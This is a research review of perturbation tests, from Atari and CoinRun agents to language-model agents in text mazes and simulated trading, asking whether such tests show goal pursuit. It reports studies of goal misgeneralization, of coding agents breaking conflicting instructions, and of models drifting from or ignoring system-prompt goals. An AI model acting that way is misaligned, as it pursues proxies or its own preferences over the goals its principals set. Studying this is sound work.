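# Can perturbation tests from game reinforcement learning show whether language-model agents pursue goals?

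## What is a perturbation test, and what has it shown about game-playing agents?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that its designers set high when things go well. In a video game, the reward is usually points. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. For arcade games, the policy is typically a neural network that takes in the last few frames of the screen and outputs a joystick movement.

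In a perturbation test, a researcher changes a game's layout, rules or starting position, leaves the trained policy unchanged, and observes what it does. The test is meant to distinguish two explanations for a high score in the original game. The agent may choose its moves because of where they lead, in which case it would choose others if they led elsewhere, or it may have learned a set of responses that happen to score. Both kinds of agent can behave the same way in the game on which they trained.

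Researchers developed these tests for networks that learn one game from scratch. A language-model agent instead uses a language model, which is a network trained on a vast body of text. The model repeatedly receives observations from an environment and replies with actions. In the Atari set-up of *Play to Generalize* (2025), for example, the model receives the current frame, the two previous frames with its replies to them, and information about the actions the game allows. Whether a perturbation test can show what goal such an agent is pursuing depends on why the test was informative about the older agents.

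### Layout, rules and starting position

Most of the evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that has been the standard benchmark for reinforcement learning for over a decade. The games' source code is closed, which makes them awkward to change. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) got around this in *HackAtari* by finding the cells in the console's memory that hold values such as a car's position, and overwriting them while the game runs.

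The method allows all three kinds of perturbation. A layout change puts Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze. A rule change alters what happens when the player or an opponent acts. In the James Bond game, for example, shots that normally fly diagonally go straight up. A change of starting position puts the mother kangaroo in Kangaroo on a higher floor. Early experiments with Breakout had already shifted the paddle and added walls, but HackAtari made it possible to run such tests across many games at once. It can also recolour objects, which doesn't change the best way to play and so mainly tests the agent's visual perception.

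### Easier games, lower scores

In May 2025, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues published the largest of these studies, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They mostly made the games easier. If a researcher speeds up the traffic in a road-crossing game and the agent's score falls, that reveals little about the agent, since a person would probably do worse too. Difficulty is a much less likely explanation if the score still falls when the researcher stops the traffic. They therefore looked for simplifications, meaning changes under which human players maintain or improve their scores.

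The clearest case from Blüml and colleagues is Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can return the ball by watching the opponent. Maps of which pixels influence the network do not reveal this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game. So Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent, which does not make the ball any harder to return. Whenever the ball travels towards the agent, their program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the paddle stands still until the agent has hit the ball back.

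The researchers tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on 32 variations of 17 games. All had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The six included PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel. The human comparison covered 15 games, with one variation each. Each of 128 people practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played the variation for 15.

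Raw scores can mislead, because a change may alter the points on offer. One variation of Asterix raises even a random player's score from about 219 to 2,063. The study's measure of performance change therefore subtracts a random player's score R from the agent's score M, in both versions of the game:

change = [(M_modified − R_modified) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent now plays no better than random. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, a change of about −85%. IMPALA's fell from 9 to 6, or about −10%, while the human players improved from −15 to −12, or about +55%.

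Over the 15 games, human scores rose on 13, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and the other algorithms did worse still. A few results show the spread (original score first, modified score second):

| Game and change | Kind of change | PPO | IMPALA | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | rule | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
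| Freeway, all cars stopped | rule | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | rule | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | layout | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Boxing, fighters swap places | starting position | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | not tested |
| Boxing, player coloured red | colour only | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |

Agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of pixels handled most of the colour changes, but many still failed when the gameplay changed.

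The human comparison supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. The participants played poorly. They lost at Pong both before and after the change, and in the modified game they finished only three points ahead of PPO. The study compares whether scores rose or fell after the change. Every participant played the original game first and the variation last, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the perturbation, although practice alone seems unlikely to explain a jump as large as the one in Frostbite, from 1,373 to 7,540. The participants also received written instructions, which the networks did not. The sample page, for Freeway, gives the objective, the scoring and the fact that all cars are stopped.

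A game that is easier for people is not always easier for a learning algorithm. To control for this, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) also trained PPO agents directly on the modified games. In Pong, an agent trained on the original game scored −12.6 against a frozen opponent, while one trained against the frozen opponent scored 18.1. The modified game was therefore learnable, and the first agent failed because of what it had learned. In Kangaroo without its monkeys and coconuts, PPO scored 0 even after training on that version. Punching monkeys earns points in the original game, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritize it over rescuing the baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys removes most of what the agent had learned to do for points. The long climb to the baby remains, but PPO had not discovered it by trial and error in either version. A score of zero in Kangaroo is therefore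 weak evidence of blind habit, because the agent may have been good at collecting one kind of reward that no longer existed.

The same problem affects the group's newest work, *JAXtari*, in which Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games so that researchers could edit the rules directly. PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games again scored lower under most changes, including simplifications. But the group warns that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous.

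A drop in score shows that the policy depended on something the researcher changed. It does not show what the agent was doing or prove that the agent had no goal. The Pong player might have been imitating a paddle, or it might equally have been trying to return the ball, with the paddle as its only way of finding it. To learn more, researchers have to look at where the agent goes when it fails.

### The coin that moved

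The best-known experiment of that sort used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated a different layout for each level, so the agents could not rely on memorising a route. They learned to run, jump and dodge through levels they had never seen.

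Then the researchers put the coin somewhere else. The agents generally ran past it, cleared the obstacles as skilfully as before, and carried on to the end of the level.

This failure differs from PPO's collapse in Pong. Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in new situations. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible. In CoinRun, that would mean dying or getting stuck, and reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, the agent "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". In CoinRun, it misses the coin but reaches the end. Both failures earn a low score, and most of the Atari comparisons report only the score, so they don't show which failure occurred.

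Success needs the same scrutiny, because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by chance. Langosco and colleagues used as their baseline how often a policy would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

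"Reaching the end of the level" is itself an interpretation of the agent's behavior. The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the tall wall that the coin used to be next to. Either agent would behave the same way at a solid wall, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back to it, while an agent that moves right should go through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time.

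Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This is plausible, since an agent trained with the coin always at the far right never needs to see it. The agent's failure might therefore be a gap in perception rather than pursuit of the wrong goal. That possibility casts some doubt on the idea that the agent notices the coin and prefers the wall, but less on the behavioural finding that it steered competently towards an outcome other than the coin.

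Can the distinction be made exact? Langosco and colleagues tried, with a comparison between two families of explanation for a path τ through the environment. One family consists of agents, each with a reward function R that it tends to maximise. The other consists of devices, which are fixed policies d with no objective. Each family gives the path a probability, averaged over its members and weighted by how plausible each member was beforehand:

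p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

where η is the prior weight. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average, the agent family explains its paths better than the device family does.

They computed both quantities in a small grid world where the start and the goal had been fixed during training. When they moved the goal, one policy still went reliably to the goal's old square, and the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was an agent. Another policy had memorised the route from the old start and moved at random anywhere else, so it got stuck when they moved the start. Both policies failed, but the formula gave the second a probability of only 0.07. The method's inventors concede that a useful prior over objectives is hard to write down and that the calculations soon become intractable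 in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward has to be.

### When a change tells two explanations apart

Moving the coin worked because an agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to go right would make the same moves in every training level but different moves in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) turns this into a definition. In its example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal R is to reach the cheese, but the mouse might instead acquire the proxy goal R′ of reaching the corner. V(π, θ; R) is the expected total reward of policy π in level θ under goal R, with later rewards counting for less.

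A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

argmax V(π, θ; R′) ⊆ argmax V(π, θ; R)

A level is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score under the true goal. A mouse that seeks the corner of a maze reaches the cheese when the cheese is in that corner, so training has nothing to correct, but it misses the cheese when the cheese is at the other end of the maze.

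Moving the cheese does not always show which goal the mouse has. If the cheese now lies on the shortest route to the corner, the mouse picks it up whichever goal it has. Langosco and colleagues dealt with this problem in another maze test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They excluded mazes where the agent could reach the gem only by going through the line, and in the remaining mazes it went for the gem 89% of the time.

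The definition compares two reward functions, but the idea extends to any two explanations of an agent's behaviour, including those that mention no goal. A distinguishing condition is then a test situation in which the two explanations predict different actions. The frozen opponent in Pong, for example, distinguishes "track the ball" from "track the paddle". Whether a condition distinguishes depends on which explanations are being compared. Moving the coin separates coin-seeking from running right, but separating running right from wall-seeking required the permeable wall. Even a large perturbation is useless if every explanation being considered predicts the same response to it.

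The definition also explains how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and that training stops once the policy's average result is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always seeks the corner loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is at most ε, training may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found such thresholds in practice. Under standard training, with levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture, agents kept seeking the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the cheese was on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, agents stopped pursuing the proxy once about 1% of the levels were distinguishing.

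Small changes to training also made a large difference in CoinRun. In the original experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with the coin scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

Results like these are possible because the experimenter controls everything the agent has encountered. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used that control on a larger scale. They trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, some in one stage and some in two, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, most of which they had never had to choose between. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object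 it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted into the second, even when the second goal shared no feature with the first. Because the agents had no other experience, Brown and Young could look to this training to explain a preference, such as one for crosses.

The CoinRun agent was in the same position. It had learned only from pixels and reward in its training environment, and Langosco and colleagues kept the test levels out of its training. It had read no description of the game, had never been told that the goal was the coin, and had no memory of other platform games in which the exit is on the right. When it ran past the coin, the experimenters could therefore rule out that it had misread an instruction or was following a walkthrough.

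## What would count as evidence that a language-model agent pursues a goal?

If a language-model agent ran past a coin, the experimenter would have more explanations to rule out. The agent's training text probably included descriptions of platform games and their exits. Its earlier moves may still be in its input, where it can copy them, and other software may have worked out part of the route. It has usually also been told what to aim for.

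*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper's counterexample is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could reduce the flow better, but the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. This difference between the rock and the firm can be observed only when conditions change.

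By this definition, most game-playing networks are not agents once training is over. Their weights no longer change, so they keep the same policy when their actions start to have different effects, and only retraining would change it. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the network and its training process together as the agent. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during play too, but the model can act differently within the same game after receiving a message that the rules have changed or the results of its last few moves. Researchers call this in-context learning. An experimenter can therefore test whether the language-model agent itself adapts, without retraining it.

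### Given goals, own objectives and goals kept over time

Any goal a game-trained agent has must come from its training. A language-model agent usually gets a goal from its prompt, so asking whether it "has a goal" can mean several things.

It is easiest to test whether a language-model agent pursues the goal it was given. If the prompt names a target square, the experimenter can move the square and see whether the agent's route changes. Even if it does, this does not show that the agent would seek that square, or anything else, without the instruction.

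An agent with its own objective would act towards an outcome that the prompt did not request, perhaps against the prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports signs of this. Coding agents broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected them. If the agents had simply lost track of their instructions, violations should be about as common in both directions. The imbalance suggests that training gave the agents preferences that the prompt did not supply, although the experiments covered only three models and three pairs of values.

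A model's choice of goal is limited evidence that it pursues goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly poorly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. A model that settles on the same goal every time might have a stable preference or might just have found something that works.

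A further test is whether an agent keeps its goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, to give the agent a goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the opposite aim. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. But as Arike and colleagues point out, an agent can also appear to keep its goal by repeating its first few trades.

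### Rival explanations and what they predict

Several processes can produce the same successful behaviour, and steady trading is one example. The table lists five explanations and what each predicts when a change makes the old moves wrong. The last explanation accounts only for failures.

| Explanation | What determines the moves | Prediction after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | Their expected effect on the outcome | The agent finds another way to the same outcome, if it can detect the change |
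| Recall | Associations with a familiar game in the training text | Familiar moves continue wherever the game still looks familiar |
| Imitation of the context | The pattern of earlier turns in the input | Earlier moves continue, and a different history produces different moves on the same board |
| Work done by the harness | The software that formats observations, stores notes or supplies tools | Adaptation depends on the software and disappears when the experimenter removes it |
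| Capability failure | An attempt at the goal, spoiled by misperception, miscalculation or poor planning | Errors increase with difficulty and decrease with help, without leading consistently to some other outcome |

Recall is hard to isolate because a familiar move is often a good one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid world presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key first. When the door was removed and the key became useless, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Recall is a plausible explanation, since keys usually matter in games. However, the system prompt explained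 the symbols for keys and doors, and the agent may have taken that as a hint that the key mattered.

Evidence for imitation is more direct, because experimenters can rewrite the history without changing anything else. Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier turns with random strings. The agent later strayed further from its goal when the input contained more of these turns. A single filler message of the same total length had much less effect in almost every case, so length alone did not explain the result. Most of the correlations between this result and the original drift were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive.

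Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, nearly all of which kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. They then had the same models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. The instruction was the same in both conditions, so Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal earlier partly because their history contained no drift. But some of the drift came from an unclear instruction. When the prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held, GPT-5-mini went from partial to full recovery.

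In another of their experiments, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that writes out its reasoning first usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Imitation predicts the failures to switch well. But the new instruction replaced the old one without notice at the top of a long input, so the two models may have missed it, which would be a capability failure.

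If an agent's harness includes a route-finder, that software may be the reason the agent walks around a wall that appears in its path, and a much weaker model might have done as well. In that case, the result would be evidence about the whole system, which may be what a user cares about, but it would provide little evidence about the language model.

These explanations can also be true together. A chess-playing agent might recall its opening moves and calculate the later ones, or pursue the goal until the position becomes too complicated for it.

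### How far a result should change one's mind

Whether a success is good evidence for goal pursuit depends on how likely the success would have been without it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two explanations, goal pursuit G and recall M, the probability of G after a success S is

P(G | S) = P(S | G) · P(G) / [P(S | G) · P(G) + P(S | M) · P(M)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that goal pursuit and recall are equally likely before a test, and that an agent pursuing the goal would pass with probability 0.8. If an agent relying on recall would pass with probability 0.7, a pass raises the probability of goal pursuit from 0.50 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.53. If an agent relying on recall would pass with probability only 0.1, a pass raises it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89.

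It would take 16 successes in a row on the weak test to provide as much confidence as one success on the better test, even if the trials were independent. Sixteen attempts at the same familiar game are not independent, because the model will probably recall the same things each time. It is better to look for a condition that distinguishes goal pursuit from recall.

A third explanation can undo much of the gain. Suppose goal pursuit, recall and the harness each have a prior probability of one in three, and the harness alone would produce a pass on the better test with probability 0.8. After a pass, the probability of recall falls to about 0.06, but goal pursuit and the harness are both at about 0.47.

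Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) addressed a similar question in *Agents and Devices*. They used Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, whether an object moving through a toy grid world was more probably an agent or a device. Langosco and colleagues later made the same comparison in their own grid world. This method is harder to apply to a language-model agent because nobody can write down exactly how an agent relying on recall would behave. Experimenters have to estimate that behaviour, for instance by running the agent in conditions where only recall could help.

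### Measuring goal-directedness

Several groups have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Its measure is how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it optimises some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, than by assuming that it acts at random.

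To make a prediction, they need to know what an imperfect pursuer of U would do. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little else as possible. In the standard model of step-by-step decisions, these policies form a family π_β. When β is zero the policy is random, and as β rises it chooses the best actions more reliably. With n actions available at each step, the measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

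MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

where a_t is the action taken in situation s_t, and the average E_π is over the actual policy's behaviour. Take a mouse that has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting π_β also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. For a coin flip the figure is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

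In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy's goal-directedness towards the stated reward each time. The measured value fell as the goal grew, even though the policy was always optimal. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it, much as in the Bayesian example.

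This measure has two limitations that matter for language models. First, the score depends on which outcomes are considered. If they include the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. Second, the measure covers only the conditions in which the agent is observed, so a model that recalled perfect play in a familiar game would score as highly as one that worked it out. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

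For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that task performance "arguably says more about capability than goal-directedness". They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and compare an agent's result with what its measured skills would allow:

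GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

Each R is an average return (total reward). R_capable is the best return possible at the agent's level of skill, so an agent that makes full use of poor skills still scores 1. In an invented example, random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the agent's skills would allow 17 cm, and the agent builds towers of 16 cm, so its score is 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight models in a world of three to five blocks. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. It could measure each block as often as it liked. In a separate subtask, it only had to estimate one block's height. To calculate R_capable, the researchers simulated an agent that made the same errors as the model made in this subtask but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.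 Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the agent also had to build the towers while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, planning and building.

Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

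The models had shown that they could measure more carefully, so these results help rule out capability failure, but other explanations remain open. An agent that recalled the right procedure and carried it out by rote would also score 1. And when Everitt and colleagues tried counting measurements as a separate sign of persistence, some weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, which is closer to imitation of the context than to determination. A low score is ambiguous too, because it reflects only how well the agent pursues the goal in the prompt. If developers also trained the model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, an agent that stops measuring early could be pursuing that aim well.

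Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy might have arisen. One is to pick a policy at random from all possible policies. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Goal-directedness is the ratio of the probabilities of getting the observed policy π₀:

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy)

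A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere and so favour policies that look far ahead. Because the probabilities involved are hard to calculate, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a policy was produced. In randomly generated worlds of ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that led back to the same state.

For language models they needed a substitute. They fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B with feedback on every token of a text, on ten tokens or on only one, and trained a classifier to tell the versions apart by their internal activity. The classifier also worked on models they had fine-tuned with a different set of mathematics problems, so the kind of feedback leaves a recognisable trace in that activity. The trace is weak evidence of a goal, because a model that received feedback on one token in each text need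 not be aiming at anything.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such number can be an objective measurement of goal-directedness. In some of their cases, nothing the agent does affects whether it reaches the goal. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese has no better route than any other, and its search looks like random wandering. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach it. An experimenter can handle these cases fairly easily with perturbations, by putting cheese in the maze or arranging that only one route leads to the black hole.

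Their objection about coarse and underspecified goals is more fundamental. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An agent that wins at chess might be trying to win, to win quickly, or to produce what looks like the record of a won game. Further perturbations can separate any two descriptions that predict different moves, but one can always write a finer description. A perturbation test can therefore support the claim that the mouse wants the cheese rather than the corner, without establishing the one correct description of what it wants.

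Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations soon become intractable when several agents respond to one another. An experimenter can often avoid this by fixing the opponent's behaviour, but will then learn less about how the agent plays against an opponent that adapts.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what behaviour in one environment reveals about behaviour in another. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects exactly. Doctors now want to use it for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models fit all the observations, but one implies that the first treatment is better for these patients and the other implies that the second is. With outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage that the AI expects from the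 second treatment could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. An observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, even knowing that it is competent and what it is trying to maximise.

Observing the AI in several environments narrows this range of possible choices. But past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice if we know only that some part of the environment will change, or if the AI is pursuing a proxy and we don't know how that proxy relates to the intended goal.

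Perturbation tests avoid part of this problem because the experimenter chooses the change and then observes what the agent does. In any single environment, infinitely many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that, in principle, an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another can recover the reward function almost completely, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. Most of what remains unknown, such as the units of reward, is harmless. One exception is that no series of experiments can rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything, because such an agent might act exactly as a coin-seeker would.

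The proof assumes that the agent has the same reward function in every environment and behaves optimally in all of them. Arghal and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold for language-model agents, and the trading experiments support their doubt. A model whose choices depend on who made the previous trades doesn't behave like an optimiser with a fixed goal. If its behaviour differs between two versions of a game, the change to the game may have altered the model's goal as well as how it pursues that goal.

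## Does behaviour survive changes of layout and starting position?

Mazes are good for finding such differences because a short program can calculate the best move from every square. Arghal and colleagues, who ran the useless-key experiment described earlier, used mazes in the most direct application of the older layout tests to a language-model agent.

Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the whole maze as text, with # for walls, _ for open floor, A for the agent and G for the goal. Each cell is one token, so the model doesn't have to work out where each cell begins and ends. The instructions tell it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, it reasons briefly, answers with up, down, left or right, and receives the redrawn grid. The researchers kept its reasoning effort low because otherwise it failed to finish reasoning about large, crowded grids even with 10,000 tokens.

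The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side and had six densities of wall, from an open room to a maze without loops. Each combination had ten random grids, which makes 300 in all, and the agent made ten attempts at each. An attempt failed if it took more than one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route. A*, a standard path-planning algorithm, supplied the shortest routes, and the main score was the share of moves that lay on one:

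accuracy = (1/T) · Σ_t 1[a_t is an optimal move from s_t]

Here T is the number of moves in the attempt, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Part of the drop in mazes comes from the scoring. If the goal is above and to the right in an open room, both up and right are optimal, so an agent moving at random would choose an optimal move half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move in four is optimal. But 66.6% is far above 25%, and the start and the goal varied from grid to grid, so the agent must have been using the position of the G. This is fairly good evidence that it pursued the goal it was given. The errors also increased with difficulty, as one would expect if they were capability failures.

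### Rotated, mirrored and swapped

For the perturbation test, Arghal and colleagues then made four altered copies of every grid: a mirror image, a copy rotated by 90 degrees, a transposed copy (rows become columns), and one with the start and goal swapped. These changes don't affect the grid's size, its wall density or the length of the shortest route. An agent that depended on an incidental feature of the layout might do worse on the copies.

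The agent did not do detectably worse under any of the four changes. Across 300 pairs of grids, the p-values for accuracy were 0.784 for reflection, 0.838 for rotation, 0.602 for transposition and 0.179 for the swap. The p-values for success rate were between 0.311 and 0.949. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour depends on information relevant to the task and not on incidental properties of the grid.

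That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. A high p-value means differences like the observed ones would be unsurprising if the change had no effect. It doesn't show the effect is zero. To argue for equality, a researcher would choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, perhaps three percentage points, and then show that the data exclude anything larger. This objection alone doesn't invalidate the result, because the estimated effects were small (at most 0.109, where 0 means no difference) and a collapse like PPO's in Pong would have been obvious.

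A more serious problem is that the grids were random. An agent that always moves right reaches the goal only when the goal lies directly to its right. If the program that draws the grids favours no direction, rotating all 300 produces another 300 random grids. The agent would gain on some pairs and lose on others, but its average would stay about the same. Comparing averages would therefore show no difference even for an agent that ignored the goal completely.

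In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine models in text mazes and observed a general preference for moving up and right, though most of the reasoning models showed less of it. Some models got stuck in upper-right corners, sometimes looping for more than 100 steps. Detecting such a bias in rotated grids would require comparing accuracy by direction, or checking whether an agent's results differ more between a grid and its rotated copy than between two attempts at the same grid.

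GPT-OSS-20B also had no habit for the rotation to disrupt. The CoinRun agent had trained on levels with the coin at the far right, so moving the coin broke a regularity that it might have learned. GPT-OSS-20B had no such history with these random grids, so neither grid in a pair was more familiar than the other. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same set-up, notes that the agent receives no earlier states or actions. It therefore could not fall into a routine during an attempt, and chose each move from the current maze alone. A changed start is more revealing when one start is much more familiar than the rest, as it is in chess.

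The experiment's design had already ruled out recall of a particular maze and imitation of earlier turns. The rotations added little to what the accuracy figures had shown.

### A key with nothing to open

The experiments with keys come closer to distinguishing an agent heading for the goal from one drawn to familiar game objects, because the two should move differently. With the locked door in place, 98.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were optimal. Without the door, 97.2% were optimal, even though the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts.

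The agent left the key alone in 83% of attempts, whereas an agent whose goal had become collecting keys would have fetched it nearly every time. Of the agent's suboptimal moves, 75% led towards the key, but this is a small effect because fewer than 3% of its moves were suboptimal. The 75% figure also needs a baseline, because a narrow corridor often offers only two ways to go, and an agent that turns the wrong way for any reason may head towards the key.

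A third maze had two equally short routes, one with a key on it. Picking up the key adds no steps, so an agent that cares only about the goal has no reason to prefer either route. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4%, against 75.5% in an identical maze without a key, a difference that could easily be chance. Its routes with and without the key present overlapped by 65.6% on average, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the key changed the agent's behaviour. But the model chooses its moves partly at random, so two attempts at the same maze would also differ. The most useful comparison would be with how often the agent takes the key's route when the key isn't there.

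The key probably does attract the agent. An experimenter could test whether this comes from recall of other games or from the instructions by giving the key's function to a meaningless symbol and, in another condition, telling the agent that the key does nothing.

### Right moves on a wrong map?

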